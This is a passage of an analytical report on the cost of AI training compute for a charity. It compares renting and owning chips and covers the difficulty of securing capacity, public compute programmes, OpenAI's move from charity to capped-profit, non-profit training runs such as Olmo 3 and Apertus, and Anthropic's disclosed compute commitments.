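A charity that needs chips for several years could buy them. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing a South China Morning Post report, gives an American price of $770,000 to $1.2 million for a server with eight B300s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives about $600,000 outside China for what appears to be the same machine. At $1 million a server, each chip costs $125,000.

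The owner also pays for things like power, buildings and staff. If hardware makes up 80% of the total cost, which is Berg and Ho's figure, a B300 costs about $156,000 to own. Over four years of continuous use this comes to $4.46 an hour, compared with $7.19 to rent one. A dollar then buys about 7.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly 50% more than a dollar spent on renting H100s.

Buying chips saves money only if the charity keeps them busy and they stay useful for long enough. If they stand idle for more than about a third of the time, renting H100s only when needed is cheaper. If the charity had to replace them after two years, owning them would cost about $8 an hour, more than the rent.

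Reselling each chip after four years for a fifth of its purchase price would bring the cost of owning down to about $3.75 an hour. Old chips have recently held their value well. Asianet Newsable cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which every Nvidia chip rented for 9% to 143% more than steady depreciation over six years would imply. But Freedom Bunker reports an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale in November 2026, and a charity that had to sell at such a time would get less.

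CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial report, says that cloud companies recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. At the B200 rent it quotes, $8.92 an hour, nine months of rent come to about $59,000. That is far less than the per-chip price of a B300 server in the United States, so the estimate probably reflects bulk prices and leaves out running costs, and a charity should not expect to recover its costs as quickly.

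Electricity is a small part of the bill. An eight-chip H100 server needs 10.2 kilowatts, according to Berg and Ho, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour each chip uses about 13 cents of electricity an hour. Construction time is a bigger obstacle to owning a data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. In its financial model of a 100-megawatt site, a year's delay costs about $550 million, which is more than the cost of a doubling in the electricity price. A charity would do better to rent space for its servers in somebody else's data centre, although SemiAnalysis reports that the price of such space has risen too.

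Buying also reduces the size of the largest possible run. With $100 million, a charity could own and operate 640 B300s, together as fast as 1,440 H100s, for four years. They would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ from renting H100s. But in any 100 days they could perform only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what the charity could get by spending all the money on a 100-day rental. Owning therefore suits a laboratory with a steady flow of experiments, while one that wants to train a large model once would do better to rent.

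### Getting hold of the chips

A charity with the money may still fail to find chips to rent. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, and half had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some of the largest specialist providers had stopped renting out single servers, so a small research group could not rent from them.

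Contract length is another barrier. Most large providers want customers to sign for at least a year and prefer two or three, but the $100 million row assumes renting 14,500 H100s for only 100 days. Under a one-year contract, the same money rents about 4,000 H100s, which could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 100-day run. That would be enough for the middle case, in which the final run would occupy all 4,000 chips for about 72 days and leave the rest of the year for experiments. But an organisation that wanted to spend its whole budget on one large run would need a provider willing to rent it many more chips for a short time.

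Large AI companies reserve much of the supply years ahead. According to SemiAnalysis, they sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, equivalent to about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They also renew their contracts for older H100s and H200s, which keeps those chips away from smaller customers. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that large companies buying hardware can also secure supplies through long-term agreements, while small ones may have to pay more.

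Small customers also pay more for rented chips. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, charged smaller customers about $15 an hour for B200- and B300-generation chips until it cut the price to between $10 and $12. The cut narrowed the gap with what Anthropic and Google's parent company were paying but did not close it. A longer commitment does not always earn a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some customers on long contracts were paying more than the current hourly rate to secure chips for later.

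Providers also care about a customer's credit, because many of them borrow to buy chips and a long contract with a reliable customer helps them get good terms. When the customer is an AI company, a large cloud company with excellent credit often rents the chips first and then rents them to the AI company, which reassures the lenders. A charity funded by yearly grants is a poor credit risk by comparison. Some smaller AI companies have agreed to pay more than 20% in advance to secure contracts of over four years. For a charity spending $100 million a year on a four-year contract, 20% would be $80 million, due before it could use any chips. A wealthy donor could instead guarantee the contract, and would pay nothing unless the charity failed to pay.

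By the end of 2026 chips had become easier to find. In November the US government tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American ones. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, reports that brokers see AI startups quietly offloading capacity. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* adds that prices for multi-year contracts have fallen sharply, while rental price indexes have stayed fairly steady. The spare chips may therefore reflect bad planning by particular companies more than a fall in demand.

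The price of small blocks of chips matters more to a charity than prices across the whole market. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, says that prices are rising considerably for large, well-connected clusters and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* (2026). He has large clusters to rent out, so his claim about them needs some caution, but the fall in prices for small blocks is more believable because reporting it does not help him sell anything. If he is right, a charity renting the 4,000 chips in the middle case would have the most room to bargain, whereas in the high case it would need tens of thousands of chips and would compete directly with AI companies.

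New financial services may help small customers a little. Ornn, a startup described in Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, finds chips for other startups willing to pay for short contracts. Several companies also want to trade compute futures, which would let a charity fix next year's price today. American regulators had not approved any of these futures by November 2026.

### Compute from governments and companies

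Researchers can get some compute free. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on computers that government agencies and companies contribute. Miller and Gelles estimated that year that the pilot had a peak speed of 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. If 400 projects shared this equally, each would have the equivalent of about nine H100s. The proposed full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers and other resources. The $2.25 billion comes to $375 million a year for researchers across the United States, less than twice the income of the single organisation in the middle case.

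The UK AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. A run the size of GPT-4's would need the whole machine for nearly four months, and a public facility with many users is unlikely to allow that. Projects apply for chip-hours instead. A grant of 10,000 chip-hours, for example, would provide about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and save the project about $30,000 at November's H100 price. That much compute is useful for adjusting an existing model or training a small one.

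Demand for public machines can exceed supply. Canada's national computing platform, which serves all the sciences, reported in 2023 that it could meet only about 20% of recent demand for AI chips. A charity also has to compete with university departments for time, and the rules may favour universities.

Companies mostly give compute as credits, which pay for time on their own machines or for the use of their models. OpenAI has offered outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits, while Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the American pilot as a whole. Credits are often worth less than their face value, because the company deducts them at its advertised price and customers often pay less than that. At October's H100 prices, $1 million in credits would buy chip time that customers were getting for about $780,000.

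Donations of whole clusters are rarer but can be much larger. In 2025 Nvidia promised $77 million in support to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the US National Science Foundation promised another $75 million. Alignment researchers have had less to share. The Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, has given them free use of a cluster of 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, equivalent to about 80 H100s. Renting 80 H100s for a year would cost about $2 million at November's price, so a donor of ordinary size could double the cluster's capacity for that year.

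### A charity that buys chips for others

In *Just Compute*, a short post on an effective altruism forum, Tyler John proposes something similar on a far larger scale. A charity would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and share them among academics and non-profits. Researchers in AI safety, AI ethics and the use of AI for science could apply for time on its cluster. Donors could reserve their gifts for particular fields, although the charity might keep a portion to spend at its discretion.

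John gives three main reasons for the idea. The charity would support socially valuable research, let good researchers do that research without joining a large AI company, and slow frontier AI development by using chips that those companies would otherwise have.

The slowing effect would be tiny. At the cost of ownership worked out above, $10 billion would buy and run 64,000 B300s, equivalent to 144,000 H100s. That is about 0.5% of the computing power that Berg and Ho project for the United States at the end of 2027. Extra orders would also encourage manufacturers to make more chips.

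A reader of the post asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge research applications. The reader also asked why researchers would want time on the charity's machines instead of money, which they could spend with any provider or on something other than compute. John conceded that running a data centre was probably too much overhead. He had wanted one partly to make sure researchers could get chips, and partly because he thought renting would take compute away from other cloud customers instead of from the AI companies. He was less worried about researchers preferring cash, since a charity that gives only compute is simpler to run and easier to explain to donors.

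One argument for owning chips anyway is that compute may be underpriced. If AI systems learn to do valuable scientific research, an hour of chip time could become worth much more, which would benefit a charity that already owned chips but not a researcher with a fixed cash grant. Rents rose during 2026, which gives this argument some support. However, a charity that rented B300s on a long contract in November 2025, at about $4.55 an hour, would also have been paying well below the market price a year later, without having to run a building.

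Another commenter thought donors would rather support their favourite research than a mixture. John replied that most major donors lack the time and expertise to vet research projects and would rather leave that to someone else. Each view is probably true of some donors.

The most practical version of the proposal is a charity that rents chips in bulk for many small groups. A university team that needs 50 chips for two months cannot sign a one-year contract for a large block, but forty such teams could share one by using the chips at different times. The chips would also be idle less often than if each team rented its own for a year. The charity would still need the field's few grant evaluators to assess applications.

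## What non-profit developers have managed to train

Among non-profit AI developers, OpenAI is the most useful test of these projections, because it began as a charity with famous donors and stopped relying on donations after a little over three years.

### OpenAI as a charity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in funding commitments. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to an account OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued it, Musk wanted a much bigger number to avoid sounding "hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. The non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of about $135 million, or less than a seventh of the announced sum.

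OpenAI's tax filings are consistent with this. Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles such filings, gives these totals:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million |

Spending collapsed in 2019 because OpenAI set up a for-profit business that year and the non-profit scaled back its own activities (Fortune, 2026).

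Emails between the founders, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, show how much compute this money bought. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 chips. Sutskever, who led its research, wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. By that estimate, Google Brain had about 170 times as many chips as OpenAI, and the purchase would have cut the ratio to 20.

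Sutskever also explained that the gap had begun to matter because new methods let hundreds of chips work on a single experiment. Before then, a large cluster mainly helped with running many experiments side by side, which he thought was worth little, so a university group could compete with Google. The new methods increased the smallest cluster with which a laboratory could stay competitive by a factor of 10 to 100. He expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might take up to $10 billion in hardware, which was 300 times OpenAI's revenue for 2017.

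In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2019 gives the purpose as helping to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later, more than seven times what the charity had received from all its donors.

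### Whether OpenAI had to take investors' money

In its defence, OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Musk agreed at the time, and in December 2018 he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In the emails' only direct comparison of donations and investment, Brockman reported in January 2018 that potential backers he described from recent talks had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The tax filings also support OpenAI's position. Revenue grew by half between 2017 and 2018, and at that rate, reaching $1 billion a year would have taken over seven more years.

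Critics reply that the founders chose this path. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI told the US tax authority in 2016 that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in developing commercial products. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk, who sued OpenAI, believes its conduct would become a new fundraising model for Silicon Valley if the courts let it stand.

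Musk's support for this side is less persuasive because he registered a for-profit company for OpenAI himself in September 2017 and now runs a competitor. The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft* describes court documents in which he wrote that it was "absolutely vital" to explain such a change without losing the moral high ground.

Other emails better support the critics' case. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions in the negotiations with Musk. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced the new company, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth. Donations had also kept pace with OpenAI's 2017 plans. Its spending rose by $23 million in 2018, more than the 5,000 chips would have cost.

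Much of this disagreement is about what OpenAI was for. Sutskever's first requirement was that it have the best AI results every year, and donations were almost certainly not going to be enough for that. A charity willing to stay a few years behind Google could have continued on $50 million a year, although it would have had to find other donors. Musk had supplied up to a third of the donations, and when he withheld money during the 2017 negotiations, Reid Hoffman, another donor, had to cover salaries.

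### Volunteers and borrowed computers

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, and registered as a non-profit in 2023. It had almost no money of its own when it trained its best-known model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which it released in February 2022. CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, provided 96 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 30 H100s. The model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on about 470 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Google used roughly forty times as much for PaLM, the largest model released that year whose training compute is known.

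A bigger volunteer project, BigScience, finished training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in the same year. It used 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer and about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That much compute was nearly a sixth of PaLM's total but only about 2% of the total for GPT-4, which OpenAI was training at about the same time.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses BLOOM to check its cost estimates. BLOOM's developers had a grant of €3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. Much of the rest went to preliminary work such as training smaller versions. The assumption that a charity would use a fifth of its compute on the final run may therefore be a little pessimistic for a group that exists to train one model.

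### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), started in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is the nearest thing to a well-funded non-profit AI laboratory. Its expenses rose from $44 million in 2021 to $145 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Pay made up about 57% of expenses in 2022, so Ai2 cannot have spent half its money on compute that year, the share assumed for the organisation in the middle case.

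Ai2 publishes the training data and code for its Olmo language models, as well as the finished parameters. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s. This would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $4.1 million at November 2026 prices.

If the chips had run at 40% utilisation throughout, they would have performed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main training used less, because the 56 days also include evaluation and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. The usual rule gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Grok 3 used about 380 times as much.

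The bill for those 56 days is about 2% of what Ai2 spent in 2024. The other 98% paid for many things unrelated to Olmo, including software for conservation and climate research, but also for the staff and experiments without which there would have been no recipe to run. Post-training alone required several experiments to find good settings for each base model. The last stage of it took about five days, at least one of which Ai2 lost to instability, and after the release Ai2 continued its best run for 21 more days on 224 chips. (It also saved work by training partly on text from other developers' models.)

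Ai2 now has more compute. In 2025, Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation promised it $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, and the first new cluster came online in spring 2026. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes Ai2's software for training models in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. On 512 Nvidia B300 chips, the software trained a model configuration with 1.2 trillion parameters at 8.58 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. In 100 days at that speed, the chips would perform 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the figure for Olmo 3.

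That speed is 38% of a B300's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, close to the 40% usually assumed when estimating the price of compute. But Tao and colleagues reached it with 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high. A charity training models of this kind shouldn't count on 8-bit arithmetic to double the compute its money buys.

Keeping staff has been harder than getting chips. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, resigned in March 2026 to work on large-scale AI. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money. At least ten people from Ai2, including the core of the Olmo team, then joined Microsoft, GeekWire later reported. Pay at Ai2 is not low, as Farhadi received about $2.1 million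 in 2024.

Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, had also stopped providing an overall annual budget and begun to consider individual proposals. The fund is a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, and according to The Decoder, it prefers applied AI to expensive work on frontier models. It could afford a much larger Olmo, so its priorities seem to limit the compute at least as much as its wealth does.

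Ai2 still trains language models. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest has less than a tenth of Olmo 3's parameters. Ai2 also published copies of the models saved throughout training so that researchers can study how abilities develop.

### Apertus

The largest well-documented training run by a non-profit developer produced Apertus, a fully open language model from two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is six times the estimate for Olmo 3 and about a sixtieth of Grok 3's training compute.

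Public bodies funded Apertus, mostly in kind. The supercomputing centre contributed more than 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related research, according to Swisscom (2025). At the H100 price of November 2026, 10 million chip-hours are worth about $30 million. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, added 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 (*ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*). According to SATW's *Compliant by design*, electricity for the training alone cost more than a million francs, and Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its chips before the US government restricted their export.

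*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes what the work involved. The Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200s, which are about as fast as H100s for this purpose, and the team used up to 4,096 of them at once. Other scientists share the machine, and preparing the training text slowed its storage system for everyone. The team also ran a program to check which websites had refused to let AI developers use their text, and it sent so many requests that outside internet providers mistook it for an attack. The supercomputing centre's engineers wrote custom code to make part of the model run at scale. A charity that rented the same chips would have to pay for this kind of help.

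Apertus can also be used to test the price assumption. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 31%, but that total leaves out failures and some other lost time. The team estimates that a repeat, including overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, at an effective utilisation of 21%. Renting that many H100-hours at $2.95 each would cost about $26 million. A dollar would then buy 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about half the round figure of 5 × 10¹⁷. An experienced team would probably do better, but a charity planning its first large run should allow for the lower figure.

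The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces an update to Apertus with image and audio understanding. In it, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### LawZero

None of these developers exists mainly to work on alignment, although EleutherAI does some research on it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero mainly to work on alignment in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build a system that predicts whether another AI's actions would cause harm but has no goals of its own.

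LawZero's initial funds equal one year's income in the low case. If it spent a third of this money on a single training run, it could buy at most about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 1% of Grok 3's training compute. At the launch, Bengio planned to start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to demonstrate the method on a small scale. He hoped this would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models. LawZero therefore has no large training run to compare with the others.

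### Companies with a similar mission

People with similar aims have raised far more by selling shares. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, raised $124 million that May in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That was almost as much as OpenAI's charity received in donations altogether. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022.

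About $500 million of the second round came from the fortune behind the FTX Future Fund, roughly sixteen times what the fund granted to AI safety projects that year. After FTX failed, its bankruptcy administrators sold the shares bought with that money for about $1.3 billion in 2024. A $500 million gift to a charity would have returned nothing to the donor.

Safe Superintelligence is a more extreme example. Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, to build a safe AI system more capable than people without releasing any other product first. By September it had raised $1 billion, the amount OpenAI had announced in 2015 and never collected. Investors received roughly a fifth of the company. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion for about 6%, at a valuation of $32 billion. The $3 billion total equals a year's income in the high case, and the company raised it with no product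 to sell. It publishes too little for outsiders to know what it has trained.

Some of these companies' investors may have cared about safety as well as profit, but Brockman's talks in 2018 suggest that even sympathetic people will invest much more than they will donate.

### The largest run without selling shares

| Developer and model | Year | Chips | Training FLOP | Share of the year's largest known run |
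|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 96 A100s | 6 × 10²² | 2% |
| BigScience, BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100s | 3.9 × 10²³ | 16% |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 1,024 H100s | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Swiss universities, Apertus 70B | 2025 | 4,096 GH200s | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6% |

Each percentage compares a model's training compute with that of the largest model released the same year, which is PaLM for 2022 and Grok 3 for 2025. Apertus is the largest run in the table, but Swiss public institutions paid for it. Excluding mainly state-funded projects, the largest is Olmo 3, which used about 0.3% as much compute as Grok 3.

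The middle case for 2028 looks ambitious beside this record. It assumes that a single charity with an income of $200 million spends $100 million on compute and completes a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the FLOP per dollar implied by Apertus, that $100 million would pay for a final run of about 5 to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of Apertus's. Ai2's total spending in 2024 was almost $150 million, and the main training of Olmo 3 the next year used about a sixth as much compute as Apertus.

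## What the largest AI companies spend on compute

Most large AI companies don't publish what they spend on compute. Google and Meta report capital spending for the whole company, including search and advertising. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and outsiders know its accounts mostly from press reports. Anthropic is the exception, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Half-year and quarterly figures in a prospectus usually aren't fully audited, but the company is legally liable if they mislead investors, so they are much better evidence than earlier outside estimates.

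### Anthropic's spending so far

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026) gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The $14.4 billion figure that also appears in press coverage is the increase between these two nine-month totals, a rise of 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

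| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

(The split between the first two quarters follows from the published half-year total and the $2.08.)

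Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, partly because it paid higher prices. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that about $5 billion of the third quarter's compute came from short-term contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. If it costs 50% more, and Anthropic bought none of it in the second quarter, then the amount of compute rose only about 48% between the two quarters, while spending rose 78%.

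Anthropic uses one pool of chips for research, model development, customers and its own staff, and doesn't publish how it divides them. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the cost of serving customers, including at most $0.64 billion for free users, from total compute spending. That share was 66% of the total, up from about 52% by the same calculation for the first half of 2025, even though revenue grew fourteenfold.

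The $5.93 billion includes the compute Anthropic's employees use when they work with Claude, so not all of it is research in the usual sense. This internal use could be large, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. However, Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available. It could probably have sold some of the capacity it kept for research.

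### What the $895 billion covers

By early November Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion from a later version of the prospectus. Only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. About $378 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Because the total covers up to 19 years of payments, it is not directly comparable with a charity's yearly income.

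The terms of the five contracts with the largest stated amounts vary widely. The amounts come from Tom's Hardware's reading of the October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | $32 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
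| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon (cloud computing, partly on its own Trainium chips) | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft (cloud computing on Nvidia chips) | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | $7 billion | If Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

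The averages add up to about $103 billion a year. Only $69.8 billion is due in the first twelve months because suppliers will deliver much of the capacity later. Anthropic records the expense when the compute becomes available, so a contract for chips that arrive in 2028 adds nothing to its 2026 spending.

Actual spending could also be lower or higher than the commitments. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract long before it has paid $120.5 billion. But the total excludes another $150–175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic can also buy more compute at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

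Other totals in the press differ mainly because they count different things. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and could not avoid about 80% of that, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That figure came from an earlier, confidential draft. The New York Times gave a total of up to $807 billion, which includes some conditional agreements, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The table of contractual obligations in the November prospectus adds up to $320 billion. The $895.4 billion total also includes leases that had not begun and contracts that Anthropic signed after September.

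### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI probably spends more than Anthropic, although the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025.

OpenAI's plans for later years are known from press reports and its executives' public remarks. Altman, its chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second isn't necessarily a cut, but neither is as firm as a signed contract disclosed in a prospectus. If OpenAI spread the $600 billion evenly over 2026 to 2030, it would spend about $120 billion a year, close to the average that Anthropic has committed to for the years before 2031.

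### From a yearly budget to one training run

xAI, Musk's AI company, did the two largest training runs with published compute estimates. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Apertus used 1.3% as much compute as Grok 4, and Olmo 3 about 0.2%. At 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, renting enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $1 billion. Anthropic's total spending on compute averaged $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, which adds up to $1 billion in less than ten days.

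Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the training compute of its models, and outsiders can only work back from budgets to guess the size of the largest runs in 2026. For Anthropic, one such calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending in 2026 | Fourth quarter equals the third | $28.7 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | Same 66% as in the first half | $19 billion |
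| All final training runs | A fifth of the previous line | $3.8 billion |
| Largest single run | Half of the previous line | $1.9 billion |
| Size of that run | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | About 10²⁷ FLOP |

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be twice the size of Grok 4's and occupy about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. The true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. Anthropic probably gets more FLOP per dollar on its long contracts than a charity would from renting, which would make the run larger. But a model released in early 2026 would have been trained partly on the much smaller 2025 budget. The estimate uses the same assumption as for a charity, that a fifth of compute goes to final runs, but Anthropic may keep even more for experiments.

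Epoch AI found that experiments take most of the compute at AI labs, so final training runs plausibly take well below half. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers have to test it at several sizes. Mistakes also do more damage in larger final runs. A company that could easily absorb the loss of a $2 million run could fall behind the frontier if it lost a $2 billion one. Epoch AI suggests that the richest labs may therefore prefer proven methods, which gives poorer labs more reason to take risks on new ideas.

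The largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A developer's yearly research budget is therefore a better guide to what it can achieve than its largest run, because the budget also covers the experiments that make a run efficient.

### Who pays for it

Anthropic's customers now pay for most of what it spends. In the first half of 2026, the company kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partners' fees and marketing reduced this to 66 cents, which went towards research compute, salaries and other costs. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. A charity that gives its models away has no comparable income, so it must raise new money for each training run.

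Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. The share sale in November brought the company itself about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and seven suppliers agreed to put in another $26 billion. The total, about $237 billion, would meet the commitments until early 2029 if revenue paid for everything else but none of the commitments. Investors' money therefore matters mainly because it lets Anthropic sign contracts years before it knows whether customers will want the capacity.

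Anthropic also leases equipment that another company borrows money to buy. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys chips and network equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report, Broadcom partly protects the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a similar $36 billion deal that was under negotiation in June.

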